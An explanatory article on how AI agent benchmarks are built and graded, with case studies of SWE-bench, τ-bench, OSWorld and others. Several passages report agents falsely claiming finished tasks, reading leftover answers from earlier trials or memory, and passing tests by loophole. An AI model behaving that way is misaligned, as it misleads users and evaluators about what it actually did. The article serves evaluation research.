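# How AI Agent Benchmarks Are Designed and Scored

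## What an agent benchmark consists of

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps. It picks an action (a web search, a line of code, a change to a database), receives the result, and picks the next one. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, together with the software that runs them and the rules for scoring each attempt. Decisions about release, funding and deployment rest partly on these scores, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. So it matters whether a high score shows the capability that the benchmark names, and how much is lost when software does the grading instead of people.

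There is no generally agreed definition of "agent." NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on AI measurement, gives a workable one in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026): an agent uses tools, makes sequential decisions in a loop, and decides for itself how to complete the task.

A simple program can mark a multiple-choice test because each question has one right letter. Agent benchmarks differ in two ways, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025): they need a working environment and tools as well as a question, and the agent's output is unstructured, such as a conversation, some code, or a set of edited files. Many different sequences of actions can be correct, so an answer key can't mark them. An early mistake also changes the environment for every later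 action, so errors compound.

The terms used to describe agent benchmarks are not yet standardised. Some groups call a "trial" what others call an "episode", and in January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, was still asking which terms the field should standardise in its call for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The most usable definitions are in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A flight booking shows how these terms fit together.

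### From instruction to score

*τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), is a benchmark of customer-service work. Its airline half has 50 tasks and a fictional database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. In an invented task that follows its rules, a silver member wants two economy seats from Denver to Seattle, with five checked bags between the two travellers and no insurance, and wants to pay with the credit card in the member's profile.

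A *task* is one test item, consisting of an instruction, a starting environment and a rule for success. The *environment* is whatever the agent can read or change, which in τ-bench's airline tasks means the database and the 13 tools that come with it. τ-bench gives the instruction to a second language model, which plays the customer. The agent sees the airline's policy document but not the instruction, so it has to ask the customer what they want.

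A language model on its own can only produce text. The *agent harness*, also called a scaffold, is the software that turns the model into an agent. The harness passes the policy and the customer's messages to the model, executes any tool call the model writes, and returns the result to the model. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and the same model may well score differently in a different harness.

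One attempt at the task is a *trial*. Suppose the agent asks for the user ID, looks up the profile, searches for flights, lists the details and asks the customer to confirm, which the policy requires before any booking. It then calls the tool `book_reservation`, and the call includes the number of bags the customer must pay for. Silver members in economy get two free bags per passenger, so four of the five bags are free and the fifth costs 50 dollars. An agent that overlooked the membership tier would apply the ordinary allowance of one free bag per passenger and charge for three. The booking would still go through, because the tool does not check the number of paid bags against the policy.

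The *transcript* (also called a trajectory or trace) is the full record of the trial, including every message, tool call and result. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends. In a flight-booking task, for example, the outcome includes whether there is a new reservation for two passengers on the right flight, with one paid bag, charged to the right card.

A *grader* turns all this into a score. In τ-bench it is a short program that makes two checks and multiplies them:

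$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the one the correct actions would have produced, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every fact the customer needed, such as a total price. If the agent fails either check, it scores 0 for the trial.

The *evaluation harness* sets up the environment, runs the trials, stores the transcripts, calls the grader and computes the scores. Model outputs vary from run to run, so evaluators usually run each task several times. If three trials out of four succeed, the task's score is 0.75, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. With 50 tasks, no single task can change the benchmark score by more than two percentage points. Requiring all of a task's trials to succeed, or at least one, gives a different score, sometimes a very different one. The best agent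 that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, built on OpenAI's gpt-4o, scored 35.2% on the airline tasks.

### The closing message and the database

Most trials of this sort end with the agent writing something like "Your flight has been booked." That message is part of the transcript, while the reservation, if there is one, is part of the outcome. The message fails to match the outcome more often than one might expect.

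In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 1,797 airline trials on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by agents from eight newer model families. The database showed that 393 trials had failed. In 45% of those failures, the agent claimed in its last message that the job was done. Advani labeled the messages by matching phrases, then checked by hand a sample of 200 labels from all three of the benchmark's domains and found 91.5% correct. A grader that relied on the closing message would have passed about 177 failed airline trials. If it also passed every real success, it would have reported a success rate of 88% instead of the true 78%.

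The share of failures in which the agent falsely claims completion depends heavily on the setting. It was only 3% in τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can independently check whether the problem is fixed. In *RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate robots, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed episodes by claiming completion, and OpenAI's Codex did so in 70.9%. Reporting failed actions back to the agent only reduced the share from 87.5% to 81.2% in one comparison. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models now include a score for false completion claims.

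### Who grades, and what they look at

Benchmarks use code, language models or people as graders. Code-based graders run tests or compare files, strings and database entries. They are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they tend to reject valid work that does not match the expected pattern. Model graders are language models that judge the work against written criteria. They can grade essays and conversations, but their verdicts vary between runs and their accuracy varies by subject, so evaluators have to compare their verdicts with human ones. Human graders are slow and expensive, but they set the standard for calibrating the other two kinds. Anthropic recommends using code where possible, models where necessary, and people for validation.

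Automated grading still requires human judgment, but at an earlier stage. In τ-bench, people worked out the one correct database for each task in advance, so nobody had to judge the trials afterwards. This only works for tasks that have one correct database. NAAIMES warns that once evaluators have decided to automate, they drift towards measuring what a machine can readily score.

Benchmark designers also choose whether to grade the outcome or the path the agent took to it. Anthropic favours grading the outcome, because agents regularly find valid paths that the designers did not think of, and a check for particular tool calls in a particular order would reject them. I think that is right, except that some requirements concern the path itself.

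An agent that books without waiting for the customer to confirm leaves the same database as one that waits. Yao and colleagues acknowledged when they published the benchmark that a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a good trial.

The number of violations that outcome grading misses depends on what counts as a violation. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 reread τ-bench transcripts from three models and found that 27 to 78% of the reported successes contained a violation, such as a misstated policy or an ignored preference. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found violations in 48 of 58 (83%) perfect-scoring τ²-bench transcripts, but one common violation was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which the policy forbids but a customer would hardly notice.

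The gap shrinks under stricter definitions. *NFTBench* (2026) covers transactions in NFTs, unique digital tokens on a blockchain, and compares grading by final state with grading of the full transcript. Final-state grading overlooked 63 failures and raised scores by at most 0.031, enough to swap the ranks of two pairs of models. It misses violations that are later undone. Even a grader that compared the initial and final states missed 239 of 254 planted cases in which an agent granted a permission and later revoked it. Full-transcript grading caught every planted violation and accepted all 366 legal alternative routes. Transcript grading therefore need not penalise unusual solutions, at least where code can recognise a forbidden step and the permitted steps can be taken in any order.

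### Two kinds of validity, two kinds of error

Zhu and colleagues reduce the soundness of a benchmark to a chain with two links:

$$\text{has the capability} \iff \text{accomplishes the task} \iff \text{grader reports success}$$

The left-hand link is *task validity*, which means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability the benchmark is meant to measure. The right-hand link is *outcome validity*, which means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent solved the task.

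Task validity can fail even when the grader works perfectly. Some τ-bench customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is then an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes these tasks without knowing any airline rules. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks. Task validity also fails when a capable agent cannot complete a task because the flight-search service is down.

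Failures of outcome validity are grading errors. A *false pass* is bad work scored as a success, and a *false fail* is good work scored as a failure. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Grader reports success | Grader reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Task accomplished** | Correct pass | False fail: the customer was happy to use either of two saved cards, and the agent charged one of them. The grader accepts only the other. |
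| **Task not accomplished** | False pass: the agent booked the right flight for one passenger instead of two. The grader checks only that a reservation on that flight exists. | Correct fail |

(Usage varies here as well. *CXBench* (2026), a customer-service benchmark that gives separate verdicts on outcome and process, reserves "false-pass" for a right outcome reached by a wrong process.)

Filling in the table requires a standard outside the grader, and people can disagree about that standard. Anthropic describes a τ²-bench booking task in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the designers planned for. The grader marked it a failure. Anthropic considers the solution better than the expected one, but an airline might disagree.

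The two errors do not simply cancel out. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $a$ the share of good work that the grader fails and $b$ the share of bad work that it passes. The reported score is

$$s = p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b$$

If a grader wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts and wrongly fails 5% of successful ones, an agent that truly succeeds 5% of the time scores 9.5%, and half of its passes are false. An agent that truly succeeds 95% of the time scores 90.5%. These errors shrink the measured gap between the two agents from 90 percentage points to 81.

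### Capability suites and regression suites

Which error does more damage therefore depends on how high the scores are, which depends on what the tasks are for. Anthropic distinguishes two uses. A capability suite is for finding out what an agent can do, and it should start with a low pass rate, since tasks that every agent already passes can't show improvement. The rate should still be above zero, because a task that a strong model fails in every one of many trials is most likely broken.

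A regression suite checks whether an agent can still do what it did before. Its pass rate should stay near 100%, and developers rerun it whenever they change the model, the prompts or the harness. A hard task can become a regression test once agents pass it reliably. The flight booking might begin as a test of whether an agent can apply baggage rules at all, and later serve to check that nobody has broken anything. Public benchmarks can change in the same way. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, rose from 40% or less to over 80% in about a year.

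In a capability suite with few real successes, false passes matter most because a handful of them can make up much of the score. In a regression suite, false fails matter more because there is little bad work to pass by mistake. If a grader rejects 5% of good work, a flawless agent scores 95%, and its developers look for the grader's error in the agent.

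## Building the tasks and their environments

Many grading errors originate in the task itself. Designers generally mine tasks from records of completed work, commission them from practitioners, or invent a small world and write tasks inside it. Mined tasks are realistic and plentiful, but nobody wrote them as test items. Commissioned tasks take a lot of expert time. Tasks in an invented world are easy to grade, but designers have to create everything in that world, including the customers.

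### Mining: the SWE-bench recipe

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, mined GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. A user who finds a bug there files an *issue*. A programmer may respond with a *pull request*, which is a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. A merged pull request therefore often comes with a description of a problem, a working solution, and tests that the programmer wrote to check that solution. Five steps turn this material into a task:

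1. Collect pull requests from popular projects. Jimenez and colleagues took about 90,000 from 12 projects written in Python.
2. Keep those that the maintainers merged, that resolve an issue, and that change the project's test files.
3. Restore the code to its state before the change, add the new tests, and run the tests twice, without the fix and then with it.
4. Keep the task only if at least one test fails without the fix and passes with it. These *fail-to-pass* tests show whether an agent has resolved the issue. Discard anything that does not install or run.
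5. Note which tests pass both times. These *pass-to-pass* tests show whether an agent has broken something that used to work.

Filtering kept about one pull request in 40, which left 2,294 tasks. The agent gets the text of the issue (195 words on average) and the old code (438,000 lines on average), but never sees the tests. It succeeds only if every test of both kinds passes after the evaluation harness applies the agent's change. A median of 51 tests per task check that existing functions still work, but in 60% of tasks only one fail-to-pass test checks whether the agent has fixed the bug.

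This method needs very little human labour, and every task comes with a reference solution. Its weakness is that the programmer wrote the tests to check whether one particular fix worked.

One task comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where a user complained that a function ignores its `copy` argument. The fail-to-pass test passes only if the code issues a deprecation warning with the exact wording, including version numbers, that the maintainers agreed on in a discussion the agent cannot read. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes this case and the clean-up that followed. OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and removed a task if any of the three found a severe fault. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In total, OpenAI removed 68.3%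 of the screened tasks.

OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from those that remained after screening. GPT-4o's score, in the best available harness, rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

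Filtering on this scale also changes what a benchmark measures. Requiring a merged change with its own tests favours small, isolated bugs, and screening for clear descriptions removes problems that an engineer would have to clarify first. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found that an experienced engineer could fix about 90% of the benchmark's issues in under an hour, and that 87% were bug fixes. Nearly half the tasks came from one project, the web framework Django.

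### The end of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

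In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. One task, from the code checker pylint, involves getting a program to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses another name crashes before any test can run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functionality that the description did not mention. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

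The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated a total error rate of 5 to 10%, after the same screening had persuaded them that the set was fairly clean. If no agent could fairly solve those 82 tasks, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and a model at 80.9% could gain only about three more points. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed."

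### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid these faults in *SWE-Bench Pro*. They collected pairs of consecutive versions of a codebase rather than relying on a tidy issue, and people wrote each task description from whatever records the project had. They added requirements based on the tests and, where it mattered, the names of the functions and classes that the tests expected. That would have fixed the pylint task. They ran the reference solution several times to remove tests that pass only sometimes, and reviewers dropped tests that were irrelevant or too broad. They also excluded changes of ten lines or fewer. The average reference solution is 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines in the original SWE-bench.

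Frontier models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two reviews of those 286 followed. In one, investigator agents built on OpenAI's Codex examined each task several times, and could read the project's code and run its tests. The code matters because an instruction that looks vague on its own may be clear to anyone who reads the neighbouring files. A researcher then read the agents' summaries and made the final judgment. This pipeline found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731.

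In the other review, five experienced software engineers judged each flagged task from its description, tests and reference solution before reading the pipeline's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken overall. Since the detailed reviews covered only flagged tasks, neither count includes any broken tasks that the first filter missed among the other 445.

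The flaws fall into four kinds, which push scores in different directions:

| Flaw | What happens | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand implementation details that the prompt does not give | False fail |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits a requirement that the tests enforce and an agent could not reasonably infer | False fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | False pass |
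| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False fail |

The automated review was weakest at identifying low-coverage tests, the one flaw that inflates scores. Its agents disagreed with the engineers most on this flaw. The engineers chose it as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents chose it in 4.1%.

A model that passes 80.3% of tasks fails only 19.7%, so if 27.4% of tasks are broken, the broken tasks it passes must make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. By the pipeline's count, low-coverage tests can explain 4.1 percentage points of that. In the rest, the model presumably got a detail right that was missing from the prompt, either by luck, by following the project's conventions, or because it had seen the original fix in training.

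OpenAI attributes the problem to the source material. Issues and pull requests are messages between people who can ask each other questions, and the tests in a pull request check one specific change. Even careful annotation can miss some of what a test depends on, because the annotator has to imagine all the correct solutions that differ from the one they are shown. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for evaluation.

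### Commissioning tasks from practitioners

Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) draws its tasks from more than 250 practitioners across 55 fields of professional work. The practitioners submit projects they have already finished, which typically took days or weeks, along with the input files, the software they used, the expected product and a way to evaluate it.

Reviewers then judge each submission much as a conference judges papers, and may send it back for revision. Engineers turn accepted submissions into working environments and test them. A committee of experts then makes a final check that the reference output is right and that the pass mark is achievable but not too easy to reach. The pool held 1,490 tasks, 960 submitted by outsiders and 530 commissioned by the team. The final check was still pending for 323 of the 1,490 tasks.

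To be admitted, a task must match real practice, take an expert substantial time, and have a product that can be checked against something observable. "Design an RPG game with monsters" fails the third criterion, but reproducing a particular existing game passes because a program can compare the maps and characters of the two versions. Reproducing a game is a real skill, but this method leaves out much of a game designer's work, which is deciding what the game should be.

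Practitioners are not always the best source of tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of office and professional computer work, compares four sources. Interviews with practitioners gave good tasks but were too expensive to scale up. Questionnaires were quick to send but yielded few usable tasks, because respondents misjudged how complex the tasks needed to be and seldom answered follow-up questions. Language models proposed tasks quickly, but these had unrealistic input files, unrelated operations strung together, and loopholes in the scoring. About 90% of the final tasks came from a small in-house team, who learned each field from tutorials and from using the software. They built each task from start to finish, which helps because a person who has to write the grader soon notices if an instruction is vague.

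### Inventing a world

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench's airline and shop environments in three stages. They first designed the databases, tools and policies by hand, keeping them as simple as they could. They then used GPT-4 to write code that filled the databases with customers, products and flights. Finally, they wrote the tasks by hand, which was the hard part because each instruction to the simulated customer had to lead to exactly one correct final database state.

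In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, but the shop's policy does not allow both the return and the exchange. Either choice would be defensible, so the instruction adds that the customer prefers whichever saves more money and wants to know how much each would save. This makes the return the only correct choice, and the agent must also mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

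Yao and colleagues found such gaps by running an agent, reading the transcript, tightening the instruction and running it again. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected every task with few or no successes. Some errors remained after that process and the later revisions. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, notes that τ-bench still contains tasks that are unsolvable or have more than one right outcome.

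### Simulated users

τ-bench uses a language model to play the customer. The model words its requests differently in each trial, which helps test whether the agent can handle varied phrasing, but its mistakes also affect the agent's score.

One kind of mistake a simulated customer can make is to depart from its instructions. It may reveal information too early, make up facts, or end the conversation too soon. The agent then faces a different task from the one the designers wrote, but the score still looks normal. For this reason, *UserProxyBench* (2026) grades the simulated user separately. It measures whether the simulator keeps to its role, not whether it behaves like a person.

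Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how closely simulated customers resemble people. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared the results with those of 31 simulators facing the same agent. On their 100-point index of resemblance, different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Simulated customers are too cooperative: they give all their details at the start, seldom sound unsure, and quietly change course when the agent makes a mistake, where a person would object. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this "easy mode" raises success rates above what agents achieve with real people.

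How far it distorts the scores is a separate question. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty and calculated the average gap between success rates with simulated and real customers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of tasks in band $b$, $N$ is the total number of tasks, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the success rates in that band. ECE stands for expected calibration error. The ECE between groups of people was 0.081, or about 8 percentage points. It was only slightly higher, at 0.096, with GPT-4o as the customer, even though GPT-4o had one of the least human conversational styles. The worst simulator, a small model trained to sound human, reached 0.220. A simulated customer can evidently produce roughly realistic scores without sounding human, and how human it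 sounds is a poor guide to how realistic the scores will be.

The choice of simulator still affects scores. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate on the retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer, so scores are comparable only when that model is the same. Their study, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also found that simulated customers overstate agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understate it on the hardest ones. These errors partly cancel in an overall average, which hides them. The simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

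*OSWORLD 2.0* gives its simulated user a much smaller role. The user speaks only when the agent asks for clarification, and answers from a fixed set of facts about the task. This is enough to test whether an agent asks when it should, and it gives the simulator fewer chances to make mistakes.

### Live and self-hosted environments

The first OSWorld, from 2024, gives an agent a Linux desktop with an internet connection and 361 everyday tasks. Some tasks use real websites. In one, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for the coming weekend, and the grader checks for particular elements at exact positions in the code of TripAdvisor's pages. When a site changes its layout, such a grader can't locate the elements and the agent fails.

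Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section, which lowered the score of the agent they tested by 28 percentage points in that section. Readers can't detect this fault from the score alone, because an agent gets a zero whether the task is broken or the agent is incapable of doing it.

XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, which made the benchmark, has kept repairing it. According to a review by Epoch AI, an update in July 2025 changed most of the task instructions, and later edits changed a further 10%. Each repair makes the benchmark fairer but also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, since an agent may do better only because a task has become possible. At the time of the review, about 10% of the tasks still depended on live data.

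*OSWORLD 2.0* uses purpose-built copies of 31 web services, including an email inbox, a bank, a team chat and a visa application portal, because live sites change their layout, block automated visitors, and accumulate histories that nobody can reproduce. Hosting the sites also lets designers give a task a consistent past, in which the bank statement, emails and receipts agree. They can also change the situation during a trial, for example with a new message that alters what the agent has to do, and make the same change for every agent.

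Copying a website takes a lot of work and makes the tasks somewhat less realistic. The copy contains only what its builders chose to include, so an agent that does well on it may still struggle with the more cluttered real site. Hosting a copy also doesn't rule out technical faults. Zhu and colleagues cite WebArena, a benchmark with its own websites, where rate limits stopped agents from completing tasks. For most purposes a frozen copy is still the better choice, because when a live site changes, a change in scores may reflect the site rather than the agents. The exception is a benchmark of research on the open web, where finding current information is the skill being tested.

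### Rules for a sound task

Most published advice begins with the reference solution, a known correct answer that the designer runs through the grader. If the grader rejects it, either the task is impossible or the grader is faulty. Zhu and colleagues recommend a program that carries out the solution automatically, so that designers can repeat the check whenever the environment changes. The check is necessary but weak, because it shows only that someone who knows what the grader checks for can pass. Every task in SWE-bench Verified had a reference solution that passed, including the 82 that OpenAI's engineers found to be flawed. For *OSWORLD 2.0*, two people who had not designed the task completed it from the instruction alone, which put them much closer to the agent's position.

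The instruction has to state everything the grader checks, or make it possible to infer. As a test, Anthropic suggests that two experts working independently should reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes. Its examples of failure involve details that are easy to overlook. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked only one location. In several tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, the instruction was to reach a certain score, but the grader required agents to exceed it, so agents that followed the instruction exactly failed.

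It is harder to decide how much an agent should have to infer. One OSWorld task asks the agent to "align the first textbox" on a slide, which could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers found the instruction hopelessly ambiguous, while the other thought its meaning was fairly clear. They noticed that vague instructions troubled people less if they knew the conventions of the work. Spelling everything out removes the unfairness, but inferring the intent is part of the job. Deng and colleagues openly accept this tradeoff in SWE-Bench Pro, which supplies requirements and function names and so tests whether an agent can carry out a specified change, not whether it can work out what is wanted.

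A benchmark also needs tasks in which the right action is to refuse or hold back. In one τ-bench task, a customer asks to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids, and the agent should decline and offer to cancel and rebook. About 8% of OSWorld's tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent has to say so. Without such tasks, developers who tune an agent to the benchmark will teach it to act every time. Anthropic ran into this problem with web search, where tests that reward only searching produce a model that searches for almost everything. Refusals need careful grading because an agent that does nothing can look as if it refused.

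Each trial should start from a clean copy of the environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading the version history that earlier trials had left behind. KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. Leftovers can also lower scores, because a single full disk or memory shortage can make ten trials fail together and be counted as ten separate failures.

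Tasks should range widely in difficulty. A benchmark can distinguish two agents only through tasks that one passes and the other fails, so a set of uniformly easy tasks stops being useful once agents can pass them all. OSWorld's typical task takes a person about two minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a corrected version of the benchmark. The same model completed 20.6% of the tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*, where the median task takes 1.6 hours. Sun and colleagues sort their tasks into tiers of difficulty, which leaves room to measure both today's agents and much better ones. The best agent they tested passed fewer than half of the tasks in the easiest tier and fewer than a tenth in the hardest.

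Tasks that no agent ever solves are suspect, though Anthropic's view that most of them are broken may go too far. Brand and Denain checked 40 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that all five leading agents had failed. Using deliberately strict standards, they judged 14 invalid; the other 26 were apparently just hard. Deleting every unsolved task would remove some of the best ones, so someone has to read the transcripts to tell which are broken.

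Checking only failures is also limited, because it finds tests that reject good work but misses tests that accept bad work. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise checking unexpected successes too. In CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites, they noticed that agents passed the test for one kind of attack every time. The attack was supposed to make a website contact a forbidden server, but the agents could pass by contacting that server themselves.

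## Checking results with code

Code-based graders check what an agent produced against something the designers prepared in advance, such as a reference answer, a set of tests or a target database. Their scores are repeatable, which is why *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) considers τ-bench well suited to studies of reliability. But a grader that scores a result incorrectly will do so every time, so running more trials does not average out the error.

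### Matching text

The simplest check compares the agent's final answer with a reference string. An exact match requires the two to be identical, while a substring match requires only that the answer contain the reference. *WebArena* (2023), a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted shops, forums and other websites, uses both. *Surfer 2* (2025) counts 45 WebArena tasks scored by exact match and 176 scored by substring match.

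Suppose the reference answer is "63 minutes". An exact-match check fails an agent that answers "1 hour 3 minutes" or puts "63 minutes" in a full sentence. A substring check accepts the full sentence, but it also accepts "not 63 minutes", "163 minutes", and a list of every duration from 1 to 100 minutes.

Zhu and colleagues measured false passes of this kind. In 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, the required answer is text copied from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database passes. WebArena's matching overstated success by 1.4 to 5.2%. Part of that error came from a language model that grades some answers. It accepted empty replies to deliberately impossible tasks, such as finding a phone number that the site does not list.

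WebArena's checks also mark some successful trials as failures. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed GPT-5.5's failures on a 165-task subset in four set-ups. In each set-up, 9 to 14 of the failed trials had done what the user asked, and counting them as successes raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Strict formatting rules were a common cause of these errors.

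The errors also distorted a comparison between trial lengths. The original grader counted 49 successes when one set-up was given 15 steps and 43 when it was given 25. After the review, the totals were 58 and 57, so grading errors caused almost all of the apparent drop.

Better code prevents many grading errors caused by formatting. *TimeWarp* (2026), another web benchmark, ignores differences in case, accents and spacing, and reads "thirteen" as a number. It matches only whole words, so "10" does not match "100". A task can also list strings that must not appear, which helps catch answers that list every possibility. WebArena also has a repaired version, WebArena-Verified. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes WebArena-Verified's audited tasks and reference answers, and *Web$hell* (2026) notes that WebArena-Verified's grader checks the recorded interactions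 as well as the final response.

Numerical answers need a tolerance, which can be too narrow. Kirgis and colleagues cite CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published research. Its accepted ranges were so narrow that they understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%.

Careful matching does not help if the reference answer is wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer wants to cancel two reservations and asks what their other upcoming flights cost. Those flights cost 402 and 306 dollars, and the agent correctly answered 708. It also took all five expected actions and left the database in the right state. The agent still failed because the grader searched its answer for "1628", a total that includes the reservations the customer was cancelling.

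### Running the agent's code

Graders can check a program by running it. A *unit test* calls one function with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests can be too strict and reject correct solutions, as the audit of SWE-Bench Pro showed, or too weak and accept incorrect ones.

Zhu and colleagues give an example from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. One function fits a curve through points and should skip any point missing its x or y value. The only test for this removes both values from the same five points. An agent wrote a patch that drops missing x values and missing y values separately, and the patch passed. If one point lacks only its x value, the two lists differ in length and the patch stops with an error. If a second point lacks only its y value, the lengths match, but some x values are paired with the wrong y values.

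*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two weaknesses in such tests. A coverage gap means the tests never run part of the changed code. A semantic blind spot means they run the code but do not check whether it does what it is supposed to do. Developers can find coverage gaps automatically by measuring which lines the tests execute. Measuring coverage would not have exposed the seaborn patch, because the test runs the faulty lines with an input that gives the same result in the right and wrong versions. *SWE-ABS* therefore also generates plausible wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them.

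Weak tests have a modest effect on scores and a larger one on rankings. Yu and others, cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that agents had passed about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without resolving the issue. This inflated scores by about 2% and made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. Ordinary agents also reveal only some of the weaknesses in tests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated graders, reports that for 28.5% of sampled tasks, a deliberate search found a wrong patch that passed.

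Adding tests does not always make scoring more accurate. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, only about half of the solutions that passed the original tests but failed an extended set were wrong. Of the tests that a language model wrote to repair weak ones, 61.9% were defective. Even sound tests check only whether code works, not whether it is ready to merge. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), none of the agent-written changes reviewed by hand were ready to merge.

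In a *fuzz test*, the evaluation harness generates random inputs, runs both the agent's program and a trusted reference program on each, and compares the outputs, so it doesn't need a list of expected results. KernelBench grades programs for graphics processors this way. Its random inputs varied the numbers in an array but never the array's shape or its layout in memory, so a program that worked only for that shape and layout could pass.

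To estimate how many incorrect programs KernelBench's original tests accept, Zhu and colleagues had the model o3-mini look for flaws in a sample of generated programs and write a test for each flaw. They checked the new tests by hand and ran them on a published collection of KernelBench solutions. The original tests had overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. This figure applies to that collection, and another agent might make fewer of the mistakes that the original tests miss.

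Some of KernelBench's functions also reveal very little about the program under test. One task asks for the mean of a softmax, a function that turns $n$ numbers into $n$ positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\text{mean}(\text{softmax}(x)) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_j}} = \frac{1}{n}$$

The answer is $1/n$ whatever the input, so a program can ignore the input and still be right every time. Changing the random inputs can't fix this, because the fault is in the task. Another function, $\text{relu}(x-2)$, returns 0 whenever $x$ is below 2. If every random input lies between 0 and 1, a program that always returns 0 passes, but it would fail if the range were widened to include values above 2.

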